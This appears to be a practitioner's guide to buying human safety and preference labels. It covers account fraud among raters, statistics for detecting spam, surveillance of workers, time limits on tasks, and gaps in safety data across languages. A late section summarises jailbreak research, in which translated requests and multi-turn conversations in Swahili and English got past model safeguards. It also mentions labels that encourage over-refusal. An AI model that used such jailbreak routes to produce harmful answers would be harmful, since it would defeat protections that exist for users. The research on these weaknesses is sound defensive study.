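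Opening an account requires a name, an address, a phone number, an identity document, tax details and somewhere to send the money. A seller who called himself Felix and used a Kenyan phone number was looking for someone in Spain to supply these. He connected through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Proxies of this kind are harder for platforms to spot than commercial VPNs, which have known addresses. Felix started the application with the reporters' Spanish number. Outlier texted that number and asked for a photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. Felix said he got ten accounts a day ready for work this way.

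The reporters then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then $30 for a browser extension, then another $50. The reporters stopped after paying $100 and never received a login.

To investigate account rentals, they posed as a Romanian account owner offering workers 40% of the earnings. At $35 an hour, the worker would get $14 and the owner $21. Six people, all from Kenya, discussed doing or organising the work. Remotasks had employed many people there until it left in March 2024. One of the six said that the owner of his Canadian account gave him 50%. Another sent images showing dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he had used. A third, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it was finding them.

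These claims come from people with something to sell, and the reporters never saw a bought account being used for work. The images are the best evidence that some people do work this way. None of this shows what share of Outlier's data comes from traded accounts. However, Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The vendors ban account resale, and Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

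A worker using a traded account may be good at the job. The man with the Canadian account said that people lose accounts by submitting poor work, and that he didn't. The laboratory might lose nothing if he writes a mathematics demonstration. But if it wants harm labels that show what people in Canada find threatening, it gets answers from Nairobi that the file lists as Canadian. Traded accounts also create a security problem, because some raters talk to unreleased models or to models without their usual filters, and the laboratory no longer knows who those raters are.

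### Why the error rate hardly moves

Suppose a share s of the labels in a two-way comparison is random, and honest raters are wrong at a rate e. Random clicks are wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is

(1 − s)e + s/2.

If honest raters get 20% wrong and 10% of labels are random, the total is 0.9 × 20% + 5% = 23%. Honest raters with slightly harder questions could produce the same figure. Agreement between two raters barely changes either, as this table shows for honest raters who make independent mistakes 20% of the time:

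| Random labels | Overall error | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 68% |
| 5% | 21.5% | 66% |
| 10% | 23% | 65% |
| 20% | 26% | 62% |
| 30% | 29% | 59% |

In Anthropic's early preference data, raters and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, so a laboratory that saw 65% agreement would have little reason to suspect that a tenth of its labels were meaningless.

Spam can even lower the error rate on harm labels while making the dataset worse. In a batch where 4% of answers are harmful, the earlier raters, who catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, get 5.2% of labels wrong. Someone who marks everything "safe" gets only 4% wrong. If that person replaces a tenth of the honest raters' labels, overall error falls to about 5.1%, but the share of harmful answers that get flagged drops from 90% to 81%.

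Individual raters are easier to judge than whole batches. If a tenth of the raters on the comparison task click at random on every item, an honest rater will agree with a colleague on about 66% of shared items, and a random clicker will agree on 50%. Over 100 shared items, chance can move either figure by about 10 points, so the two groups overlap only slightly. Over 20 items, it can move them by more than 20 points, which makes agreement rates nearly useless for telling the groups apart.

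When a laboratory duplicates 5% of items, just under a tenth of each rater's work is on shared items, so a rater has to finish about 1,050 tasks to reach 100 shared ones. It makes more sense to duplicate half of each new rater's first 200 tasks and duplicate fewer after that. Hidden tasks with known answers can partly replace the duplicates.

### Traces in the records

| Problem | What shows in the records | Innocent explanation |
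|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The same text on many tasks or accounts | Stock phrases from the guidelines |
| Random clicking | Impossible speed, one side chosen too often, agreement near chance | Very easy items, unusual but considered views |
| Several accounts, one person | Shared devices or payment details | Relatives or flatmates who both do the work |
| Sold or rented account | Odd working hours, a change of skill after onboarding | Night work, travel, a harder project |
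| Careless rating | Good agreement on short items, poor on long ones or late in a session | Long items are harder for everyone |

The simplest test is how quickly a rater submits. Two 300-word answers take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so nobody who submits after ten seconds has read both. One such case means little, because a rater can quickly reject an answer that opens with nonsense, but a hundred in a row suggest that the rater isn't reading the answers properly. The test misses cheats who leave the page open for two minutes before clicking, which raters on hourly pay have a good reason to do.

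Position bias is easy to measure if the software shuffles which answer appears on the left. An honest rater should then pick the left side about 100 times in 200. By chance, roughly one honest rater in 400 will have a count below 79 or above 121. On a project with 5,000 raters, that is about a dozen honest people, so a vendor shouldn't ban anyone for a count of 123. Chance can't plausibly explain a count of 170. The test won't catch a script that picks at random, because it also picks the left side about half the time.

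Shuffling the positions of the answers also limits the damage from careless raters. If the newer model's answer always appears on the left, a rater who always clicks left votes for the newer model every time. Shuffling makes this error random rather than systematic.

To detect gibberish and recycled explanations, software can split each text into overlapping runs of five words and count how many runs two texts share. Two people who independently explain why an answer about bleach is unsafe will share a few. If explanations from two accounts share most of their runs, one person probably wrote both or one account copied from the other.

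Payment details help to find someone who runs many accounts, because the earnings from all of them have to reach that person. They are much less useful against rented accounts. The account owner is a real person with a real passport, gets paid in their own name, and passes on a share privately, so everything on file matches. Working hours may help. If a Canadian account is busiest at 3 a.m. Toronto time, someone in Nairobi may be using it, because it is mid-to-late morning there. But working hours reveal very little if the account is Italian, because Kenya is only an hour or two ahead of Italy.

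A change in skill after onboarding is often the best clue that an account has changed hands. The vendor can compare the entry test and the first week's work with later work, looking at writing style, agreement with colleagues and typing rhythm together. A new project or new guidelines can also cause a sudden drop in quality, so the comparison should include other raters who made the same switch. If they all got worse, the account probably hasn't changed hands.

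The pattern of mistakes can also separate careless raters from random clickers. A random clicker does no better on easy pairs than on hard ones. A careless rater who skims will get obvious pairs right but do badly on long ones, and may improve after a warning or with shorter sessions.

### Wrongful bans and monitoring

Vendors sometimes ban contractors by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, thousands of pages in all, and found lists that marked contractors as cheating, including some whom Scale had banned by mistake. These accusations were therefore stored with very little protection. The lists can't be used to estimate the rate of wrongful bans, because they include only the mistakes that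 somebody noticed.

Measures applied to many accounts at once catch even more honest people. In *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, a commentary on a Nigerian news site, Ukoh (2026) reports that Outlier demanded strict identity checks after TikTok creators posted guides to getting round its location rules. According to Ukoh, the checks froze thousands of accounts, including those of people who had worked quietly for months, but he gives no source for the number. These workers had broken the location rules, but that isn't evidence of whether their labels were good or bad.

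Bans also hurt honest raters more than organised cheats, who can buy new accounts for about $70 each. The manager who lost 40 accounts was looking for more. An honest rater has one identity and can't buy another without cheating.

Better identification would reduce some of these mistakes, but it also raises privacy problems. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* objects to both tracking and biometric checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays Reuters, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers and recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session.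 Workers also had to send identity documents and face video to the verification company Persona, repeatedly and without explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, adds that, by noyb's account, Scale never answered workers' requests for their own data.

No regulator has ruled on the complaints. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that Scale calls them "unfounded and inaccurate" and says it discloses its practices, gets consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately.

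Fraud prevention is a fair defence of some of this monitoring. Repeated face checks can catch an account that changes hands after the identity check at sign-up. They stop someone who has bought an account, but only inconvenience someone who rents one and needs the owner present for each check. An owner who keeps half the pay may well agree to that. Mouse and keystroke records can expose scripts and skimming. But the complaints also list trackers linked to LinkedIn and Google, and Rijo mentions Facebook and TikTok. It's hard to see how sharing data about a rater's work with an advertising company would help detect spam.

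A vendor could get most of the benefit with less intrusion. It could record activity only on the task page, not share the records, and ask for another face check only when several signs suggest that someone else is using the account. It should also explain why it is asking and delete the images after the match, because workers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password, and Scale's record with shared documents raises doubts about how well a vendor would protect the images.

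As with suspected chatbot use, the vendor can set data aside on weaker evidence than it needs to ban a rater. It should keep paying for completed work while it investigates, and a person should review the records before any ban. Low agreement with other raters isn't enough on its own, since it may reflect a minority view.

The laboratory should ask the vendor how many accounts it removed, how many raters appealed and how many got their accounts back. If the vendor discovers in week five that a rater has been clicking at random since week two, the laboratory can use the rater identifier stored with each label to find and remove that person's earlier work.

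## Setting time limits for raters

Honest raters also sometimes work too fast because their vendor allows only a few minutes per task. Their activity records can look like those of people who click without reading. Most public information about such limits comes from workers who rate Google's models.

### What raters of Google's models have said

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the vendor Appen, wrote to the US Congress, warning that the speed of the work could make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, "faulty" and "dangerous" (Alba, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Bloomberg, 2023). Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) later quoted him as saying that raters could get two minutes for something that takes 15. In September, he gave the limit as two or three minutes for a task that takes ten (Stackhouse,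 *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, 2023). Neither figure comes from a timed test, but in both the limit is less than a third of the necessary time.

Stackhouse also said that an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts for days or weeks. Raters could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed that AI flagged raters for being slow and said that Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba.

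Alba drew on documents and interviews with six current workers. The documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. They also told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One sample answer gave the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film, an error the guidelines treated as minor. Another example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug. Google replied that some of these raters may have been judging tone and presentation instead of accuracy, and that ratings did not directly change its models' output. A rater who skipped a fact check may therefore have been following instructions, and someone could later use the ratings as if a person had checked the facts.

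In June 2023 Appen dismissed six of the raters, including Stackhouse, citing "business conditions". Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) announced a complaint to the US labour board, and the six got their jobs back before the end of the month.

Later complaints came mainly from workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary with about 1,400 raters on Google's products. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that one team heard its workload would grow after colleagues lost their jobs. Content moderators had to be 97% accurate, while a new rule limited how many questions they could ask each other. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said Hitachi was responsible for working conditions. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products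 said they had lost their jobs without warning that August. The workers allege that the dismissals were partly meant to silence protests over pay and conditions.

The accounts agree across several vendors and more than two years, and the three-minute deadlines are also documented. But many of the people who spoke were in a dispute with their employer, which gave them a reason to describe the worst tasks. Others may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation. None of the accounts shows how many more mistakes raters made because of the limits.

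### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers more vendors. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages can't be applied to US data workers in general.

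Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those (at least a third of the whole sample) said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because of the limits, and 33% did so frequently every week.

The best-known finding, that 87% regularly get tasks they lack training for, overstates how often this happens. It seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". About 20% said it happened several times a day and 26% several times a week, while 37% said "sometimes", which could mean once a month. Asked about the training itself, 36% called it ineffective and 15% highly effective.

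The interviews are more useful than the percentages because they show how time limits interact with pay. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A contractor on GlobalLogic's Google projects said she checked facts all day and also had five minutes per task.

A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described adversarial tasks in which raters earned nothing unless they got the model to misbehave within two hours. This gives raters good reason to reuse old attacks or count trivial slips as successes. It may also make the model look easier to break than it is, because the laboratory sees only the successful attacks if failed sessions expire and never reach it.

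### One comparison on a timer

Suppose a rater has to compare two answers of 500 words each. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes four minutes and ten seconds. With plausible guesses for the other steps, the whole task looks like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read both answers once | 4 min 10 s |
| Look up one rule in the guidelines | 40 s |
| Check two facts online | 2 min |
| Decide and fill in the form | 20 s |
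| Total | 7 min 10 s |

With a three-minute limit, a rater can read the first answer and 220 words of the second, with no time left to choose between them. Five minutes is enough to read both and fill in the form, but leaves only 30 seconds to consult the guidelines and check the facts.

Measured times are close to this estimate. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, with no facts to check. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes, so a five-minute limit would have cut off at least half of them. Individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest person covered the 900 words in each pair at 500 words a minute or more, which suggests skimming, but excluding that person changed the study's result about as much as excluding someone much slower.

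Other tasks need far less time. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people made 2,100 harmlessness judgements at a median of 48 seconds each, not counting long pauses. A three-minute limit would have been generous for these judgements. A complaint about "three-minute tasks" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how long the items were.

### How haste could change the labels

A rater who can't read everything has to judge by what is quickest to see, such as length and layout. A short time limit therefore seems likely to strengthen raters' existing preference for long answers, which *JudgmentBench* (2026) also mentions. Fluency and a confident tone are also quicker to notice than mistakes.

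For example, suppose a user asks whether vinegar and bleach are safe to mix. One answer says in two sentences that they are not, because they release chlorine gas. The other has headings and 400 confident words on cleaning a bathroom, and recommends the mixture in the fifth paragraph. A hurried rater could easily choose the second. Training on that pair would then push the model toward longer answers and dangerous advice.

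Raters who don't read the whole answer could mislabel harm in both directions. A rater who stops at the first alarming word might mark a thriller scene about poison gas as "unsafe" although it gives no method, and such labels encourage over-refusal. The same rater might mark an answer "safe" if it opens harmlessly and gives the amounts of each ingredient only in its last paragraph.

If most raters on a project take the same shortcuts, their errors are systematic. Agreement might even rise, because raters can agree more easily on which answer is longer than on which is correct.

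### Experiments on speed and accuracy

Several experiments suggest that time limits can help. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search query, with and without time limits. The limits improved agreement with editors' judgements, and 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results. A person reads about 120 words in 30 seconds. That is often enough to tell that a document is about the wrong subject, but a rater who has read only 120 words of a 500-word safety answer can't know that the rest contains nothing dangerous.

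*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds, then name the breed. Average accuracy was 88%, 98% and 96% respectively. With ten people per group, the gap between the last two may well be chance. Accuracy fell most on pictures in which the dog was small, from 95% at one second to 69% at a tenth. When the study combined three people's answers and required a two-thirds majority, more than 99% of the resulting labels were correct even in the tenth-of-a-second group. But only 161 of that group's 250 photographs reached the majority, compared with 212 in the one-second group.

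Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, pushed workers to a speed at which they were bound to make mistakes. The method shuffled the items and modelled each worker's reaction delay, which let it correct many of the mistakes afterwards, and it was often ten times faster than ordinary majority voting. It suits quick judgements such as verifying an image or naming a topic, but it does little to correct mistakes that workers make because they didn't look up a fact.

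Studies that only record how long people choose to take are harder to interpret. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that slower judgements were better on some items, worse on others and no different on the rest. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected annotations suggested by an AI, and the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy. In a more detailed model, more time was associated with higher accuracy and fewer missed corrections, but also with more unnecessary corrections.

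All such records are difficult to interpret because hard items take longer and also produce more errors. In an older image dataset with no time limit, Lim and colleagues found that 2,425 people had spent longer on the images they got wrong, while only 118 had spent longer on those they got right. A manager who concluded that the extra time caused the errors would shorten the timer. To find out what a limit does, someone has to assign it at random.

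### A trial that would settle it

A laboratory could run the trial during the calibration weeks of a contract. Experts would decide the correct label for each of 300 items without a time limit. Some items should test the suspected shortcuts: a longer answer with a false claim, a harmless answer with an alarming word near the top, and a long answer with dangerous content at the end.

The laboratory would then randomly assign 90 raters to a three-minute limit, a five-minute limit or no limit. Each rater would label 100 of the items, so that every item gets ten labels under each condition. All raters should get the same guidelines and hourly pay, because differences in either could explain the result.

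That gives 3,000 labels per group. About 900 per group would be enough to detect a rise in errors from 15% to 20% if every label were independent, but more are needed because one rater's labels tend to resemble each other. At $50 an hour, and assuming raters take seven minutes per item when there is no time limit, their pay comes to about $37,500, plus the experts' fees. That is a substantial expense on a $500,000 contract, though a vendor could spread it over many contracts.

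The trial should also compare fast and slow labels at equal cost. Suppose raters get 20% of items wrong in three minutes and 12% wrong in nine. For the price of one slow label, the laboratory can buy three fast ones. If the fast raters' mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of items, and the fast labels are the better purchase. If the raters all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20% of items, and the laboratory should pay for more time.

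### Limits, pay and skipping

Until someone runs such a trial, the safest way to set a limit is to run a pilot without one. The vendor should time short and long items separately and set each limit so that about 90% of the pilot work would have met it, since a limit at the median would make half the work late. The vendor should then keep the limits fixed until the items or guidelines change. If it recalculates them from recent work, raters who hurry to stay under the average will lower it, which shortens the next limit. Lim and colleagues also recommend pilots, and advise letting people submit early because some participants with the longest viewing time had wanted to move on.

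Paying per task can make raters rush even without a time limit. A rater who earns $2 per comparison makes about $17 an hour by doing the task above properly and $40 an hour by doing it in three minutes. Unpaid work adds to the pressure to rush. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) recorded 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that searching for tasks and other unpaid work took a third of their time, which cut their median pay from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour.

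Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly, so a vendor may impose a strict timer. If pay stops when the timer runs out, as the Telus worker described, the hourly wage becomes a piece rate. For harm labels and comparisons that require fact-checking, it is probably better to pay for all the time worked and speak to raters who are consistently slow. Piece rates are less risky for short items that have been timed reliably in a pilot. Under either arrangement, raters should be paid for tasks that expire, and red-teamers should earn the same whether or not the model misbehaves.

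Raters need a way to skip an item without losing pay or access to work. The skipped items will tend to be long and difficult, so they should go to another rater with more time and the right knowledge. If they return to the general queue, they may circulate until someone careless takes them. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under that policy, a layperson may rate an answer about drug doses only on its spelling and tone.

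## Buying safety data in languages other than English

An order for safety data in ten languages is best treated as ten separate orders, because the supply of qualified raters varies by language. A vendor may have thousands of raters who can judge French but only four who can judge Igbo, and it may use machine translation to make up for the shortage. An average over the whole dataset can hide bad data in one language.

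### Native, adapted and machine-translated text

Native speakers can write the prompts and answers themselves, and they know local quarrels that an outsider would miss. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Kenyan post claiming that certain horrible things happen only in Luo Nyanza. A reader who doesn't know that the Luo are an ethnic group could take this for a remark about a place and miss that it blames them. But native writing is slow, and writers tend to cover the subjects they come across. If the Hausa prompts are about ethnic politics and the French ones about drugs, a laboratory can't easily compare its model's behaviour in the two languages.

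Alternatively, native speakers can adapt English items, keeping the intent and changing the wording. For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each of 12 South Asian languages. They had instructions to avoid literal translation, keep any harmful intent, and flag anything untranslatable. Reviewers then checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28 (3.9%). At that rate, about 200 of the unchecked translations would also have needed replacing. Adaptation gives every language the same set of prompts, but it leaves out any harm that the writers of the English prompts didn't think of. *IndicSafe* reduced this problem by using writers who knew the region.

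Machine translation costs almost nothing but loses the most meaning. The software often misses idiom and tone, and it can repeat the same mistake wherever a phrase occurs. Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse (2023), in *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language*, put common Hausa insults through Google Translate. One vulgar insult came out as "father's cousins", and a phrase meaning "idiot, donkey" came out as "wow what". A reviewer who read only the English would have marked both as safe. Newer translation software may do better on these phrases, but a laboratory without Hausa speakers cannot check whether it does.

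### An audit of 25 language slices

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru checked how well public claims about multilingual data hold up for individual languages in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026). They chose Hausa, which has little text and data despite having over 100 million speakers; Swahili, which has a moderate amount; and French, which has a lot. They collected 20 datasets, which they divided by language into 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

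The team filled in the same 31 fields for every slice, including who wrote the text, whether native speakers reviewed it, how well raters agreed, and what the licence allows. They checked the entries against each paper's methods and per-language tables, then the description in the data repository, and then the released files. They graded six kinds of gap from "none" to "severe". The team acknowledges as a weakness that only one person graded each slice and that it didn't measure agreement between its members.

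Opening the files revealed that some datasets were incomplete, missing or overlapping. One paper described 986 Hausa prompts, but its release contained 300. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that was supposed to contain them did not exist. Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so a laboratory that acquired all four would get much less new text than their combined size suggests.

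Onuoha and colleagues also found two datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the Hausa text, when it had been translated. For TukaBench, the authors wrote the prompts in English, translated them by machine and had native speakers correct the result. For UbuntuGuard, African experts supplied the original questions, but language models wrote the rest in English and Google Translate produced the Hausa. Both papers explain the process in their methods sections, so the readers most likely to be misled are those who see only a summary, such as a vendor's sales page.

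Only six of the 25 slices came with a figure for agreement between raters on labels in that language. Some of the others had an agreement figure averaged over all languages, or a comparison between people and an AI judge, but neither shows whether two Hausa speakers, for example, would agree on a label.

Counting native slices makes Hausa look well served, with five of seven, compared with three of eight for French. The picture changes when the count is by type of harm. This table gives the best source available for each:

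| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Native | Translated |

The lack of self-harm data is probably the most serious gap, because people often hint at suicide instead of naming it, and the hints differ between languages. Swahili, unlike French, has native data on misinformation, because researchers collected tweets about an election. The available data therefore depends on local interests as well as resources. Even in French, one set of 25,000 natively written prompts has no human harm labels.

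Onuoha and colleagues found their datasets by following citations and expect they missed some. They looked at research datasets, which are only indirect evidence about what vendors deliver privately. A laboratory could still fill in the same form for its own purchases, and it could also ask the vendor questions.

### The Hausa slice that missed the threshold

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) provides the audit's clearest comparison between languages. The team paired dialogues with policies of five to eight rules for how a model should behave, translated both into African languages with the same software, and had a GPT-based tool score the translations. They set the pass mark at 70% after one native speaker of each of four languages read 20 pairs.

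| Language | Average policy score | Average dialogue score | Test pairs scored | Test pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 93.30 | 96.99 | 435 | 435 |
| Ewe | 95.33 | 96.93 | 345 | 345 |
| Hausa | 66.37 | 93.31 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | 54.32 | 92.37 | 317 | 144 |
| Igbo | 42.62 | 92.36 | 388 | 98 |

The Hausa dialogues passed easily, but the Hausa policies fell short on average. A mistranslated rule can do more damage than a clumsy dialogue because it changes which answers count as violations.

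Onuoha and colleagues are only partly right that the failing Hausa slice stayed in the release. Abdullahi and colleagues removed every test pair in which either half scored too low, including 190 of the 468 Hausa pairs. To save money, however, they did not score the training data, which is the part a laboratory would be most likely to train on. If the training pairs fail at the same rate as the test pairs in each language, about 670 of the 1,656 Hausa pairs and nearly 1,400 of the 1,854 Igbo pairs are below the threshold.

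The audit treats the gap between Hausa and Swahili as a sign that quality is lower for languages with fewer resources, but the rest of the table doesn't fit that pattern well. Ewe has only a few million speakers and scored higher than Swahili on policies. The translation software may handle rule-like sentences badly in some languages, or the scoring tool may give some languages lower scores for the same quality. Either way, a buyer can't use a language's size to predict which slice of the data will fail.

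### The Kenyan kappa of 0.13

The Kenyan part of the data that Maronikolakis and colleagues collected had the lowest agreement in the audit, a kappa of 0.13, even though the project was unusually careful. It hired local fact-checkers to gather and label posts because they knew the communities involved.

The task was designed to be harder than telling hateful posts from harmless ones. The collection contains no neutral text, so the two Kenyan raters had to decide whether each post was derogatory, exclusionary (roughly, inciting discrimination) or dangerous (inciting violence). They agreed on 58.1% of posts overall but on only 11.8% of those labelled exclusionary.

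When the researchers discussed the inconsistent labels with the raters, they found a dispute about the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups then in power. One rater counted them as minorities because other groups often unite against them, and the other did not. This disagreement could affect the severity label, since the definitions depend partly on whether the target is vulnerable. The guidelines had no rule for the case, so hiring better raters would not have solved the problem. The team added a category for large ethnic groups and had the raters relabel every post the change might affect, including those they had agreed on.

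The figure also isn't specific to Swahili, because only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan posts were entirely in Swahili. Another 2,695 were in English, and 2,081 mixed the two. In the same project, kappa was even lower for Brazil (0.08) and India (0.11). The Kenyan data has the lowest kappa in the audit only because Onuoha and colleagues did not include Portuguese or Hindi.

### Agreement in IndicSafe, and labels that change in translation

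Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report, for each language and type of harm, how well human annotators agreed with GPT-4o, which judged the models' answers. These figures don't measure how well human annotators agree with each other. Kappa was lowest for Nepali (0.57) and Punjabi (0.60) and highest for Bengali (0.67) and Hindi (0.69). By type of harm, it ranged from 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions, with misinformation (0.59), political manipulation (0.61) and caste and gender discrimination (0.61) also near the bottom.

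The human check covered 3,000 answers, or about 250 per language, which gives each language's kappa a margin of error of roughly 0.08. Chance alone could produce the differences in kappa among the twelve languages even if their labels were equally reliable, so these results are not good evidence that Nepali labels are worse than Hindi ones. The order of the categories is more believable, because people also find a political rumour harder to judge than instructions for a crime.

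A buyer with no Igbo speakers might translate the answers into English and label the translations. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) suggests that this changes the labels. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o label model answers in the original language, then label English translations of the same answers. They did this for two experiments, one in which users made requests in Igbo or Swahili and another in which the model was instructed to reply in those languages.

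| Answers | Number | Harmful in the original | Harmful in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, first experiment | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili, first experiment | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Igbo, second experiment | 169 | 47.9% | 57.4% |
| Swahili, second experiment | 171 | 49.7% | 49.1% |

In three of the four sets, translation into English produced more "harmful" labels. The totals understate how many labels changed, because some changes cancelled out. Among the first 163 Igbo answers, 31 went from safe to harmful and 14 went from harmful to safe, so 28% of the labels changed. Labels also varied with the translation software. When the researchers added a second translation program, the original and both English versions of each Igbo answer from the first experiment received the same label only 60.3% of the time.

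GPT-4o may be poor at Igbo and miss harm that it detects in English. The translation may also make an answer sound more dangerous or more coherent than it was. No native speakers of Igbo or Swahili checked the labels, so nobody knows whether the label on the original or the translation was right. Translation might also affect human labelers differently from GPT-4o. Until someone tests that, harm labels based on a translation should carry a note, and a native speaker should read the answers whose labels change.

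### Does weak data make models less safe?

A few years ago, translating a harmful request into a low-resource language was often enough to get past a model's safeguards. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites a success rate of 79% against GPT-4, compared with under 15% for languages with more data. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that this weakness had largely disappeared. When they sent single translated requests to seven models, only one model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language.

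Longer conversations still led to harmful answers. In Swahili, 41.8% to 70.9% of them did, depending on the model. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the rates don't describe current ones.

In their audit, Onuoha and colleagues found little safety data with longer conversations in Hausa or Swahili. Apart from a re-test and a set about fraud and data leaks, the only such data was UbuntuGuard's machine-translated text. Single messages by native speakers were much more common. Models are weakest where data is scarcest, which Onuoha and colleagues describe as a correspondence, not a cause.

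The English results are the main reason to doubt that poor Swahili data explains the weakness. The same models gave harmful answers in 52.7% to 83.6% of the English conversations, a higher range than in Swahili, even though English has far more safety data than any other language. The single-message data is also poorly matched to the weakness that disappeared, since most of the native material consists of tweets labelled for hate or abuse, which wouldn't obviously teach a model to refuse a dangerous request.

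The review also notes that models follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. A model may therefore fail to recognise a harmful request, or fail to give a usable answer to one. In isiXhosa and isiZulu, Marx and Dunaiski found fewer harmful answers but more gibberish. Nawal and colleagues used a language model to sort the non-harmful Igbo and Swahili answers of four small models, and it classed only 17.9% as real refusals. Most of the rest cited the language as the problem or were unusable. As in Anthropic's early data, an answer can count as harmless because the model failed.

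Outsiders don't know what data the laboratories trained on. The laboratories may have bought little conversational data in these languages because nobody had yet shown them the weakness. A laboratory could settle whether data quality causes the weakness by training two copies of a model that differ only in the quality of their training data in one language, then testing both in that language.

### What to put in the order

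The order should name the region, dialect and script as well as the language. "Swahili" could mean the Swahili of Dar es Salaam or the mixture of Swahili and English that many Kenyans post online, and a rater from one place may misread text from the other. If the laboratory's users mix languages, the data should include mixed-language text. Every slice in the audit used the Latin alphabet, although some people write Hausa in Ajami, an Arabic-based script.

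For each row, the vendor should record whether a native speaker wrote the text, adapted it or corrected a machine's version, and name any software used. A second native speaker from the named region should then review a share of the rows, including those written by native speakers. One Hausa dataset in the audit consists of 14 test prompts by a single author, with no native review. Records of pasted text can also reveal raters who secretly use machine translation.

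Agreement should come separately for each slice, with the underlying counts, because an average over ten languages mostly reflects the largest ones.

Back-translation is a cheap extra check. Software translates the foreign text into English, and someone compares the result with the English original. It works best for finding missing sentences, reversed meanings and lost warnings, but it can't certify that a text is good. A prompt about bleach and ammonia might use textbook words that no shopper would recognise and still come back as perfect English. A real insult, on the other hand, may come back as "father's cousins" and look like a mistake. The laboratory should therefore ask a native speaker about a poor match rather than reject the row automatically. The back-translation should also use different software from the original translation, which makes it less likely that the same mistake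 will happen twice.

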